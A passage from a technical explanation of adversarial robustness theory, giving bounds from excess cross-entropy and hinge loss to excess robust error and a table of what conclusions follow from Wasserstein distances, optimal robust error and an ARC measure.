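where 2.62 stands for (3 + √5)/2. In one of Frank's examples, the inputs lie in two separate intervals, with a 25% chance of "cat" in one and 75% in the other. The budget is too small to carry an input from one interval to a point within reach of the other, so leaving the data unchanged is an optimal attack and a = 1/4. For cross-entropy, an excess loss of 0.001 then allows at most about 2 percentage points of excess robust error.

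A weaker bound holds whenever the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy, even if the two classes are arbitrarily close to equally likely at some attacked inputs. Consider two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, means 1.4 apart and ε = 0.2. With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), and Frank's estimate of how much attacked data has nearly equal class probabilities, an excess loss of one in a million still allows about 8 percentage points of excess robust error. The bound gets worse as ε approaches 0.7, where uniqueness fails. Whether these bounds are the best possible is an open problem. They apply to arbitrary measurable scores, so they do not guarantee that a network of a given size can approach the minimum loss.

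### Which conclusions follow from each quantity

In the table below, the optimal robust error is that of the full two-class distribution unless the row refers to a sample.

| Quantity | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Small conditional Wasserstein distance | Every non-constant classifier has similar average robustness on both distributions with equal label shares | Training on one distribution gives a robust classifier, or robust accuracy is similar at the same budget |
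| Large conditional Wasserstein distance | The transfer theorem gives only a weak guarantee | A particular classifier loses robustness |
| W∞ at most δ for every label | Robust accuracy at ε on one distribution is at least that at ε + δ on the other | Robust accuracy is similar at the same budget |
| Large W∞ for some label | At least a little mass has to move far | Most of the mass has to move far |
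| Low optimal robust error | Some measurable classifier is robust | A given network can represent it, the data are sufficient to learn it, or training will find it |
| High optimal robust error | Every classifier has at least this error against an attacker with unlimited computation | An efficient attacker can find all the errors |
| Low optimal robust error on a sample | Some classifier is robust on that sample | The optimal robust error of the full distribution is low |
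| High optimal robust error on a random sample | After subtracting an allowance for sampling, we have a lower bound for the full distribution | The computed value is itself a lower bound for the full distribution |
| Small ARC | No discriminator does much better than guessing except at small budgets or on a small share of the inputs | The synthetic inputs are close to the real ones, or their labels are right |
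| Large ARC | The conditional Wasserstein distance is at least four times as large | Training on the synthetic inputs cannot improve robustness |
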